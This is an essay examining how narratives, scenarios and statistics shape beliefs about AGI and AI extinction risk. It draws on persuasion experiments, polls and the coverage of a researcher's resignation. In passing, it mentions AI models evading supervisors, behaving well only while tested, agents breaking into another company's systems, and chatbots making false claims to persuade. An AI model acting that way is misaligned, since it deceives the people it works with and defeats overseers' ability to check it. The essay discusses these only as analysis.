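Imagining an outcome did not affect every prediction. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups did not differ in the record they predicted. Perhaps predicting a record made students think about particular opponents, so the imagined season influenced them less. If so, asking for the components of a forecast might reduce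 the effect, though Carroll did not test this.

Scenario consultants sell businesses the idea that imagining several futures cures overconfidence, because each story could correct the others. For his book *Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock tried the method on political experts, having them imagine many futures for the Japanese economy and many ways Canada might break up or hold together. The economist Bryan Caplan described the results on Econlib (2006).

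Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should when exactly one outcome can happen. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158%. Thinking about each future had made it seem more likely to the experts, without making the others seem less likely. If they had scaled their answers to total 100%, an outcome they gave 40% would have fallen to about 25%.

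The experts most prone to this error were specialists whom Tetlock calls foxes, open-minded people who draw on many ideas and usually forecast well. A fox who knew a lot about Canada could presumably fill in the details of almost any scenario for it. The experts he calls hedgehogs, who rely on one big theory, were protected by their dogmatism because it led them to scoff at the stranger scenarios.

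Caplan adds that the exercise made people less accurate by leading them to raise their estimates for events that did not happen. This is weaker evidence against scenarios than the totals, because it comes from only two countries. If Quebec had seceded, the exercise might have seemed to improve the forecasts, but a total of 158% is a mistake whatever happens. The organisers of a later forecasting tournament kept the useful part of the method by teaching people to imagine more futures, while warning them to keep the total for mutually exclusive outcomes at 100%.

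A reader of AI scenarios can easily make the same mistake. Someone who reads four incompatible accounts of how AGI will first arrive and gives each a 25% chance has no probability left for a fifth account, or for AGI never arriving.

### Absorption in a story

A long story can also affect belief by absorbing the reader. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, call this absorption "transportation" and describe it as a blend of attention, imagery and feeling. They measured it with 15 questions, including whether readers' minds had wandered and whether they could picture the characters. In three of their four experiments, students read a story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall.

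Readers who were more absorbed thought such killings happened more often. In the first experiment, which had 97 participants, the difference was about one point on an index combining two questions with eight possible answers each. In the second, 69 students went back through the story and circled its "false notes", the parts that contradicted a fact or didn't make sense. The more absorbed half circled an average of 4.13, compared with 10.52 for the less absorbed half. Students who said they enjoyed hard thinking did not circle reliably more than the others.

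These results fit the idea that absorption reduces counter-arguing, but Green and Brock had only measured how absorbed the students were. Counter-arguing could instead reduce absorption, since a reader who keeps noticing mistakes will find it hard to get lost in a story. Green and Brock had tried to control absorption by giving readers different instructions, but the instructions made little difference, apparently because the murder story was too gripping.

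They succeeded in the fourth experiment with a milder story, in which a starving boy and his dog are stranded on the ice and neither kills the other for food. Some students read it normally, while others had to look for words too difficult for a child of about ten. The students looking for difficult words were less absorbed and agreed less with the story's view of loyalty and friendship, averaging 4.65 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.86 for those who read normally. People who had read no story, or an unrelated one, averaged 4.50.

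This is the paper's best evidence that absorption changes beliefs, and the change is small. The readers who hunted for words also remembered slightly less of the story. When Green and Brock adjusted for scores on a memory test, the difference in beliefs was no longer statistically significant, but it remained significant when they used another measure of comprehension.

Telling readers that a story was fiction did little to reduce its influence. In the first three experiments, about a third of readers could not correctly say afterwards whether the story had been labelled fact or fiction, so the label might not have registered. In the fourth, Green and Brock made readers confirm the label before they began. Nearly all of them remembered it, but it still made no difference to their beliefs.

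Green later had 152 students read about a gay man attending a reunion of his college fraternity. In *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, she reports that the more absorbed readers also found the story more realistic. This is another correlation, and readers may simply get absorbed more easily in a story they find realistic. In a review of the research, Green and Appel (2024) write that stories change people "at least temporarily". A brief or small change would not explain a lasting conviction that AGI is near, although people who follow AI news hear similar stories repeatedly. None of these experiments compared stories with statistics, so they don't show which persuades better.

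Yudkowsky has also warned against generalising from fictional evidence, which means reasoning from a novel or film as though its events had happened. A person who expects machines to rebel because of the *Terminator* films is making this mistake. So is someone who dismisses the danger because it sounds like *Terminator*, since depicting an event in a film doesn't make it less likely.

### Futures that are hard to picture

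The eight-step story had a 43% chance of coming true, but AGI could also arrive in some other way. Suppose there are two further routes, independent of the story and of each other, and each has a 20% chance of leading to AGI. AGI then fails to arrive only if all three routes fail, so its probability is

1 − (0.57 × 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.64.

The outcome is therefore much more likely than the most detailed story about it. If a critic proves that the original story is impossible, the estimate should fall to 36%, not to zero. The 64% figure assumes that the routes are independent. A long shortage of computer chips could block all three, and each additional shared obstacle like this would lower the true figure further.

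Tversky and Kahneman warn that people who judge probability by constructing scenarios tend to rate an outcome reached through a series of likely steps above an equally probable one that can happen in many unlikely ways. A careful plan's success is therefore easier to imagine than its failure, which could happen at any step. A plan with eight necessary steps, each 90% likely to succeed, fails 57% of the time. This applies equally to a company's plan for building AGI and a plan for keeping it under control.

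Tversky and Kahneman found the same difficulty in a test with words. They asked students how many seven-letter words ending in "-ing" they would expect to find in four pages of a novel, and the median answer was 13.4. Other students gave a median of 4.7 for seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter. Every word in the "-ing" group has "n" as its sixth letter, so the second number should have been at least as large. The larger group seemed smaller because its members are harder to call to mind. When students had a minute to list examples, they produced on average 6.4 words ending in "-ing" and only 2.9 with "n" as the sixth letter.

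People also underestimate how likely something is when they can't think of how it would happen, as LeCun did with what language models could learn from text. Failing to think of a way is good evidence against an outcome only after a thorough search.

The same weakness affects estimates of both danger and disappointment. A catastrophe that comes about in a way nobody has described will seem less likely than one with a detailed plot, even if the undescribed ways are more probable taken together. People who judge by what they can picture will also underestimate the probability of a future in which AI transforms some kinds of work, fails at others for various unrelated reasons, and never reaches a day that anyone could call the arrival of AGI.

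## Do stories persuade better than evidence?

In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024), the economists Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann compared stories directly with statistics, which Green and Brock had not done. At first, statistics changed people's estimates slightly more than stories did, but the statistics lost most of their effect within a day.

### What people remember a day later

Participants learned about three imaginary products and estimated the chance that a randomly chosen review of each was positive. They knew that every possible number of positive reviews was equally likely, so the sensible starting estimate was 50%. An accurate answer improved their chance of winning $30.

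Each participant then received a statistic about one product, a story about another, and nothing about the third. A statistic might be that 4 of 13 randomly selected reviews were positive. A story reported one randomly selected review and added six or seven sentences about the reviewer's experience. In one story, a man called Justin gets stale fish from a rude waiter and decides never to go back.

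Both contain real information. If k out of n sampled reviews are positive and the product has many more, the best estimate of the chance that another review is positive is

(k + 1) / (n + 2).

Four positive reviews out of 13 give an estimate of 5/15, or 33%. Justin's single negative review gives 1/3, the same estimate, even if the reader ignores the details about the fish. But the estimate from 13 reviews is firmer. One more positive review would raise it only to 38%, while it would raise the estimate from Justin's review to 50%.

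An earlier version of the paper, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2022), gives the average change in participants' estimates, measured from 50%.

| Information | Effect immediately | Effect a day later | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistic | 20.6 points | 5.6 points | 73% |
| Story | 18.3 points | 12.3 points | 32% |

The participants' estimates initially changed by about as much as their information justified, so the stories did not mislead them. But overnight, without learning anything new, they mostly went back towards 50% for the product with the statistic.

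Graeber and colleagues explain this by how people retrieve memories. When people see a product's name again, they search their memory, where similar but irrelevant memories compete with the right one. They can easily confuse one set of review counts with another, but they have few other memories involving Justin. The next day, 61% of participants correctly recalled that they had received a story and whether it was positive or negative, compared with 27% for statistics. Only 7% could give the exact statistic. Among participants who remembered both the type of information and whether it was positive or negative, stories and statistics affected estimates almost equally.

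Further experiments support this explanation. The gap between stories and statistics grew as the number of products rose from one to three to six, which gave participants more to confuse. Stories also lost more of their effect when they resembled one another. When participants imagined a typical review while reading a statistic, the statistic's immediate effect didn't change, but its effect the next day was larger. Imagining an election result made Carroll's students reason less accurately, but here imagination helped people retain an estimate they had good reason to make.

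Emotion seems to matter less. Participants remembered emotionally neutral stories 49% of the time, compared with 61% for stories with a clear slant and 27% for statistics.

### When people learn that a story is irrelevant

A slanted story can also keep some of its influence after people learn that they should ignore it. In *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) asked 1,500 people to estimate, for each of four imaginary companies, what share of analysts' evaluations were positive. Participants saw one analyst's recommendation for each company, alone for two companies and with a supporting story for the other two. Each recommendation had a 50% chance of being about a different company. Participants gave an estimate, learned whether the recommendation was relevant, and then gave another estimate.

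An analyst's opinion of a different company has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it provides no evidence about this one. Participants who learned that the recommendation was irrelevant should therefore have returned to their starting estimate. They nearly did when the recommendation had come alone, with about 1 percentage point of its effect remaining, but 4.2 points remained when it had come with a story. The difference persisted even when participants knew before seeing the information that it was irrelevant.

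Musolff and colleagues suggest that a vivid story makes people picture the company and think of similar ones, which shifts their starting point before they consciously weigh the recommendation. They can later undo the conscious adjustment but not the earlier shift. Some don't notice the shift. About a third of the effect came from people who said the story had not influenced them. People were also more confident after an irrelevant story than after an irrelevant recommendation, although their estimates were less accurate.

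Replacing the slanted stories with neutral ones removed the effect. Neutral stories were still memorable in the product experiment, so the two advantages of stories seem to have different causes. Distinctive details make a story easier to remember, and a positive or negative slant helps it keep influencing people after a correction.

A shift of four points is small, like moving from a 20% to a 24% chance of AGI. It could matter more if the effects of many such stories added up, but the experiment did not test that. Brockman's anecdote about the physicist might have a similar effect. If the problem turned out to be a routine exercise, listeners might drop the claim about mathematics but still feel a little more impressed by the model.

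People who want to persuade seem to know that words work better than numbers. Musolff and colleagues cite research by Thaler and others in which experts were substantially more likely to use words instead of numbers when they wanted to persuade than when they wanted to inform. The company leaders who predict AGI without giving a probability may also be trying to persuade, or they may just be unsure what number to give.

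According to ECONtribute's *Why we prefer stories to statistics* (2026), Zimmermann proposes answering false stories with equally emotional stories based on true facts. That might work, but the experiment didn't test it, and a true story about an unusual case can also mislead.

### Why reviews of the research disagree

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments to estimate an average effect. Researchers have used the method to compare stories with statistics since at least 1997, when Allen and Preiss published *Comparing the Persuasiveness of Narrative and Statistical Evidence Using Meta-Analysis*. The findings were still mixed more than twenty years later, when Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020) tried to reconcile them in *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*. Much of the disagreement arises because the reviews measured different things.

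Some reviews examine whether stories persuade at all. *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) reports a correlation of 0.17 between exposure to a story and beliefs that agree with it. On standard statistical assumptions, someone who had read the story would agree with it more than someone who hadn't about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the story had no effect. The effect is real but modest, and it doesn't show that a table of figures would have been less persuasive.

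The answer also depends on whether researchers measure what people believe or what they plan to do. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2015), a meta-analysis aimed at health campaigns, found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on intentions. It explains this by arguing that beliefs depend mainly on thinking and intentions more on feeling. Someone might learn the risk of a disease from a statistic but book a test because of a patient's story. If the same holds for AGI, a story could prompt people to sign a petition or buy shares in a chipmaker without much changing when they expect AGI.

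Freling and colleagues conclude from 61 papers that the more persuasive kind of evidence depends on the audience's emotional involvement. Anecdotes were more persuasive when the threat was severe, the issue concerned health, or the message was about the audience's own lives. The reverse was true when involvement was low, for example when the issue affected other people. A forecast that AI will automate accountancy may therefore be a distant economic question to a nurse but a personal threat to an accountant, who would then be more open to an anecdote about a colleague losing a job.

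Timing should matter too, since the effect of statistics faded quickly in the product experiment. *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) combined 14 studies that measured effects both immediately and later. Stories influenced attitudes and intentions more than non-narrative messages did at both times, and influenced behaviour more at the later one. The two did not differ in their effect on beliefs.

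That seems to conflict with Graeber and colleagues' finding that participants' beliefs depended more on stories than on statistics after a day. But Graeber and colleagues compared stories with statistics such as "4 of 13", while a non-narrative message in Oschatz and Marker's review could be a brochure with reasons and explanations, which offer more to remember. Imagining a typical review made a statistic last longer, which also suggests that numbers fade less when people have something to connect them to.

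### Stories about environmental risk

In debates about the environment, as in the debate about AGI, people have to judge large future harms that they cannot observe directly, and much of what they know comes from experts and campaigners. Choi, Chen and Guo (2025) combined experiments on environmental messages in *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* and found that stories increased people's perception of risk and their intention to act. Statistics affected attitudes only under some conditions, and worked better when they described the audience's own area. Video strengthened the effect of stories on perceived risk.

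This fits the health research on intentions, but if statistics are better at changing beliefs, the result for perceived risk is more surprising. One possible reason is that "risk" can mean how likely a harm is, how bad it would be, or how worried people feel. A film about a flooded town could make viewers much more worried without changing how often they think towns flood. Anyone testing a story about AI catastrophe would need to ask people how likely they think a catastrophe is, as well as how worried they are.

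The comparison with environmental campaigns is limited because AGI has no historical record. Campaigners can cite statistics on past floods and temperatures. The closest equivalents for AGI are benchmark scores, which do not measure its arrival, and surveys of forecasters, which report opinions.

### Chatbots that win with facts

Stories look weaker when an AI model does the persuading. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 adults in Britain. The researchers assigned each model a position to argue for and, at random, one of eight instructions, such as to tell compelling stories, to appeal to the other person's moral values, or to present a lot of facts and evidence.

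A preprint of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports that models were most persuasive when instructed to use facts and evidence. This instruction raised agreement by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points when models were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Every other strategy, including storytelling, was at least 0.9 points less effective than using facts and evidence. Strategies that produced more checkable claims also tended to persuade better, with each additional claim associated with a further 0.3 points.

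But many of the claims were false. When told to use facts, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, up from fewer than 10 with other instructions, but the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. That works out to at least nine false claims per conversation, compared with about two with other instructions. An AI system checked the claims, but its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

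"It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. He thinks a chatbot that has to supply many facts runs out of good ones and starts using bad ones. One of the study's experiments supports him. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. The number of claims people heard seems to have mattered more than whether the claims were true.

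A long list of facts can therefore persuade people without giving them much evidence. The researchers chose which side each chatbot would take, so it would have produced a list whether or not its position was right, and the list's existence has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Individual facts on it may still be good evidence, but a listener needs to know which facts the chatbot left out. Science News describes a related American experiment in which chatbots supporting Donald Trump moved Kamala Harris's voters almost four points towards him, while chatbots supporting Harris moved Trump's voters about 2.3 points towards her.

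Much of AI's advantage over human persuaders also seems to come from the amount of information it gives. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. AI changed people's views by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write, while AI's averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it.

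That result doesn't prove that facts alone made the difference, since a shorter reply also leaves less room to explain or answer objections. After the practice sessions, the debaters made 1.6 more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness did not improve by a statistically significant amount. At 0.3 points per claim, though, the expected gain is only about half a point, which is too small for the experiment to detect reliably.

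These studies also don't show that facts persuade better than stories when the speaker is a person. The storytelling instruction asked a model to share personal experiences, but a chatbot has no childhood or workplace to talk about. Participants also knew they might be talking to an AI. A former OpenAI employee's story about what happened in the laboratory could be much more persuasive than a chatbot's invented anecdote. Jillian Fisher, a researcher quoted by Science News, says it is still unclear why reciting facts makes chatbots more persuasive but not people. She suspects people see machines as less fallible.

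### How far the findings apply to AGI

In the chatbot experiments, AI tried to persuade people about politics. Graeber and colleagues asked about products, and Musolff and colleagues asked about companies. These results apply to beliefs about AGI only by analogy, unlike results from experiments that show people messages about AI risk and measure their response.

The finding about memory is the most likely to apply to the debate over AI, because it concerns how people keep similar pieces of information apart. Someone who follows AI news reads about many benchmarks, percentages and predicted dates, which are easy to mix up. An account of an AI system escaping from a laboratory is harder to confuse with other news. The advantage of stories over statistics grew when participants had to keep track of more products, and the same could happen as people follow more AI models.

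The chatbot results are harder to apply to essays and speeches about AGI. Conversations with a chatbot changed opinions 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message written by the same kind of model. An essay can't respond to a reader's objections, so one full of benchmark scores may persuade less than a chatbot citing the same scores. The experiments also measured agreement with political positions, and someone can agree more strongly that governments should regulate AI without thinking AGI any more likely.

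If the memory finding does carry over, readers' estimates could drift even if they react sensibly to everything they read. Suppose a reader gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2040. In one evening, she reads a survey of forecasters that justifies lowering her estimate by 10 points and an insider's story that justifies raising it by 10, so she stays at 30%. If the two effects fade as they did in the product experiment, by the next day the survey will lower her estimate by only 2.7 points and the story will raise it by 6.8, which puts her at about 34% even though she has learned nothing new.

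She could avoid this by writing down her estimate and her reasons for it. When asked what they remembered, only about 1% of participants in the product experiment mentioned the estimate they had given the previous day. Graeber and colleagues excluded from their analysis anyone who admitted to writing the information down, since a person with notes does not have to rely on memory.

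## Where do public beliefs about AI risk come from?

The experiments on product reviews and company news show that people can remember a story for longer than a statistic, but they don't show what people believe about AI. Pollsters have asked about that directly, and in American polls since August 2025, the share of people who appear to take extinction from AI seriously ranges from 16% to 73%.

### Five questions about extinction

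Polls on AI risk produce very different figures, and much of the difference comes from how the questions are worded. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, reports the highest figure. Public First found 63% in a survey of 2,064 adults for Politico (described in The Blaze's *Poll*, 2026). Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports 27% among 3,008 registered voters. YouGov found 16% in 2025 and 45% in 2026, each in a sample of about 1,100 citizens.

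| Poll | Date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | How concerned are you that future AI systems could threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Politico, in The Blaze | September 2026 | How great is the risk that AI destroys humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| YouGov | April 2026 | How concerned are you that AI will cause the end of the human race? | 45% very or somewhat concerned |
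| The Argument, in Jain | June 2026 | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
| YouGov | August 2025 | Which causes of human extinction are most likely? (Choose up to three) | 16% chose robots or AI |

The questions are shortened here. One person could answer all five honestly and be counted on both sides of the debate. Suppose she thinks AI has a 2% chance of wiping out humanity. She may well be "somewhat concerned" about this and call 2% a moderate risk because the stakes are so high. But she would say that extinction from AI is unlikely, and she would not choose AI from YouGov's list if she thought nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic were all more likely. Those were the three most popular choices, with 55% choosing nuclear war.

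Headlines often lose these distinctions. Common Dreams reported the Politico result under the headline *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, although the question was about risk, not fear, and the largest group in that 63% had chosen "moderate".

Earlier questions in a survey can also affect answers to later ones. In April 2026, YouGov asked respondents about the end of the human race after asking about deepfakes, harmful weapons, conscious machines and the use of deadly force, so they had already been thinking about what AI might do wrong.

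Some people also seem to agree with whatever statement a pollster offers. Android Central (2025) reports a YouGov survey for Yahoo under a headline saying that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity. In that survey, 61% thought it likely that AI would keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence". Five months later, 54% told YouGov that AI was likely to become more intelligent than people or already was. Those shares add up to 115%, so unless opinion shifted between the two surveys, at least 15% of people would have agreed with both statements.

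Even people who call extinction likely rarely treat it as urgent. In The Argument's poll, 25% of voters called extinction likely but did not name AI as one of their two most important issues, while about 2% did both. Only 6% of voters named AI at all, so most of them must have had a reason other than thinking extinction likely. Jain thinks the danger stays theoretical for people until they see AI affect their own lives. Some respondents may call extinction likely to express a dislike of AI, or may expect it too far in the future to matter to this year's politics.

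### When the worry began

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) tracks general attitudes toward AI over a longer period. The share of American adults who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It rose to 52% in 2023, as ChatGPT came into wide use, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since.

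Fear of extinction has been fairly steady too. YouGov has asked Americans several times how concerned they are that AI could end the human race. In an early poll of 20,810 adults, 46% were very or somewhat concerned. That share was 43% in November 2023 (YouGov, 2023), 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June 2025 (YouGov, 2025), and 45% in April 2026. The June 2025 poll has a margin of error of about 4 points. If the March poll was about as precise, the difference between them has a margin of nearly 6 points, so much of the 6-point rise from March to June could be chance.

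Between March 2023 and February 2026, METR's time horizon for the best models grew 180-fold, but public fear of extinction from AI hardly changed. This is probably because most people's survey answers don't depend on measurements of AI at all. People who had expected AI to improve that fast would also have had no reason to become more afraid, but few members of the public can have had such a precise expectation.

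Younger people's views have changed more. Gallup (2026) found that 47% of adults under 30 think AI does more harm than good, up from 27% in 2024, although their familiarity with AI had grown. Pew's title links young adults' worry to jobs, and 64% of YouGov's respondents in April expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs. People who use AI don't necessarily share this worry. In YouGov's June 2025 poll, 51% of people who used AI tools at least weekly expected AI to affect society positively, and 27% negatively. People who like AI probably use it more, so this doesn't show that using it changes anyone's mind.

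### How much fiction can explain

Many scholars blame films and novels for public fears of AI. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, most participants traced the dominant accounts of AI to the imagination of science fiction authors, not to the state of the technology. One participant from the arts and humanities praised the stories in books by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, two well-known writers on the dangers of AI. The participant said these stories make the subject very easy to talk about, but added that this doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there. This is the availability heuristic again, though the evidence here is experts' opinions about the public, and the study didn't measure the public's beliefs.

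The science writer Philip Ball makes a similar argument in *Prospect*. He traces the idea of a threat from artificial beings from Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) through Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872) and Čapek's *R.U.R.* to *Blade Runner* and *The Terminator*. He thinks the AI industry has exploited this history to set the terms of the debate.

Americans' concern about AI jumped between 2022 and 2023. That timing would be odd if films were the main cause, because Americans knew *The Terminator* just as well in 2021 as in 2023. Fiction could have given people a ready picture of what might go wrong, but something else must have made them apply it to a real product.

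People's worries are also closer to news stories about forged videos and human criminals than to the wars against machines in these films. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same order. In YouGov's April poll, 63% were very concerned about misleading deepfakes and 18% about the end of the human race.

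Polling gives one hint that a familiar image of a threat makes people more concerned about it. When YouGov asked about the possibility that "a technology" would end the human race, 41% were concerned. AI is a technology, and so is the nuclear bomb, which Americans consider a more likely cause of extinction. Concern about any technology should therefore be at least as common as concern about AI, but it was 4 points lower than in the April poll on AI. The gap is within the margin of error, so it may be due to chance. It could also be a weak version of the conjunction fallacy, in which people are more concerned about "AI" because it brings a story to mind, unlike "a technology".

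### What headlines do

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people. They randomly assigned participants to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks, a causal effect that a survey of beliefs alone could not have shown. News coverage can therefore be a source of such concern, at least for a short time.

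Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested the complaint that talk of extinction in this coverage draws attention away from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions. They found no sign of this, as people who read about catastrophe stayed just as concerned about present harms. Participants were also much more worried about present harms than about extinction.

The complaint can also be about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI overlook documented social and environmental harms. A person can worry about two things at once, but a parliamentary committee that spends an afternoon on superintelligence can't use that time to examine biased hiring software. Experiments on individual readers cannot test for that kind of distraction.

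*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines a version of the institutional argument in which talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which in turn distract from present harms. The paper casts doubt on both steps. ChatGPT could instead have led to the investment, which could then have led to the talk of extinction. Pew's figures are consistent with this order, since general concern jumped just after ChatGPT appeared, but they don't rule out that the talk came before the investment. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to a *Nature* editorial that dismissed "tomorrow's AI doomsday", suggests that people can care about both present and future risks and the connections between them.

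### An audience that heard the full argument

Unlike a headline, a book has room for a detailed argument. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in 2025, argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The book also deliberately uses stories. Chapters open with parables, and the middle part follows a fictional AI that escapes human control. A parable, like any story, gives readers a reason to reconsider if it teaches them a new argument, but its vividness alone is not a reason.

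In March 2026, Soares spoke about the book at Harvard. He talked for about 13 minutes, the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience then asked questions. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys.

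Respondents estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, though most respondents (61%) did not change their answer. Those who knew little about the arguments beforehand were the most likely to raise their estimate.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
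|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

We would expect this pattern if people were reasoning well, because an argument should change the mind of someone who hasn't heard it before and have little effect when heard again. But we would also expect it if newcomers were easier to persuade because they didn't know the objections. The drop among experts is only two people out of ten.

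Kestin and Soares take the accompanying rise in confidence as further evidence that people had updated their beliefs, but it is weak evidence that they had good reasons for doing so. In the experiment by Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann, irrelevant stories also made people more confident and their estimates less accurate. At Harvard, the newcomers' confidence rose the most, by 0.8 on a five-point scale, after about an hour with one speaker.

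The audience's estimates before the talk may be more revealing than how much they changed afterwards. People who knew little about the arguments gave estimates about as high as people who knew them well. Those who knew little must have got their estimates from somewhere other than the detailed arguments, or chosen the event because they were already afraid. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, though their question did not assume that companies would proceed unimpeded.

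The study had no control group, and one of its two researchers was the speaker trying to persuade the audience. Another 40 people filled in only the first survey, and if some of them left because they were unconvinced, the average change is too high. The surveys also can't separate the effect of the arguments from that of the speaker's manner, and they don't measure the effect of the book's parables. Researchers could test the parables by giving some readers a chapter with its parable and others the same chapter without it.

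### A resignation in September

In the second week of September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in a series of posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes his most widely spread claim, that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports more than 125 million views.

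Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend (alignment science), replied that Coxon was correct. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote of the chance that AI kills all humans. He added that current models are not an extinction threat and that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Samuel Marks, another senior Anthropic researcher, also supported Coxon.

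Ball points out in Prospect that none of this was new. Bostrom had published *Superintelligence* in 2014, the physicist Stephen Hawking had given similar warnings, and Yudkowsky and Soares's book had been out for a year. He suspects that people reacted to the posts because their unease about AI had already been growing. Trust may also have played a part, since someone who has just given up a job at an AI company may seem more believable than the person running it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

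### What a resignation is evidence of

Coxon's departure is good evidence that he meant what he said. He left Anthropic after four months, and employees there receive no shares until they have stayed for six. Someone trying to raise the value of the company's stock would have waited two more months. He could still have wanted other rewards, such as attention, but sincerity is by far the most likely explanation, and Ball also accepts it.

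The posts are also good evidence about what some insiders believe, because Hubinger and Marks confirmed those beliefs in public under their own names. They are weaker evidence about AI developers in general, because Coxon wrote in the same thread that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". By his account, the belief is much more common at one company than at the other.

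Knowing what insiders believe does not establish whether they are right. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade. Anthropic attracts people who worry about this danger, so someone was likely to resign publicly over it sooner or later, whether or not the danger is real. The reader might put the chance of such a resignation this year at 90% if the danger is real and 80% if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then 1.125, so a resignation should raise the reader's estimate from 5% to about 5.6%.

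An insider's report of something outsiders couldn't know should change a reader's estimate more. If Coxon had revealed a secret test in which a model spent weeks evading its supervisors, and the reader thought such a test six times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't, the estimate would rise to 24%. But he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors. He worried about what a company would do as the pressure to win grew. His statement that models now routinely recognise when someone is testing them deserves more weight than his resignation, because a model that behaves well only during tests would pass them.

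The supporters are not independent witnesses, since Coxon, Hubinger and Marks worked at the same company, read the same arguments and probably talked to one another. The fact that thousands of AI researchers didn't resign isn't evidence of safety either. Hubinger kept his job while putting the chance of extinction at more than one in ten, so staying doesn't show that a person thinks the danger is small.

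### The objections to the coverage

Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, directs most of his criticism at the journalists. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, he pointed to OpenAI's agents breaking into another company's systems that summer. Ball says he could have made up that story without any inside knowledge. He also complains that nobody seemed curious how Hubinger arrived at 10%, a number he thinks had no basis. On the BBC's *Newsnight*, Geoffrey Hinton called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable", and the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, also found the coverage "uncomfortably short on answers".

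These are fair criticisms of the interviews. If a journalist had asked Hubinger for his reasoning, viewers would have had more to judge than his job title. Ball applies the same standard to optimists such as Hassabis, who has forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade. But the subheading of Ball's article goes further, claiming that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. That is too simple, because insiders do have an advantage in judging the next model, even if not in forecasting the next ten years.

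The linguist Emily Bender, whom Ball quotes in Prospect, objects to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". She argues that journalists treat people from the industry as authorities, whether they promise wonders or warn of disaster, and ignore critics or use them only as designated sceptics. Her point applies well here, because whether AI could kill everyone depends partly on computer security, biology, and how governments and companies respond to emergencies, and a pretraining researcher may know little about any of these. This is a reason to interview more kinds of expert, though we can't assume what they would conclude.

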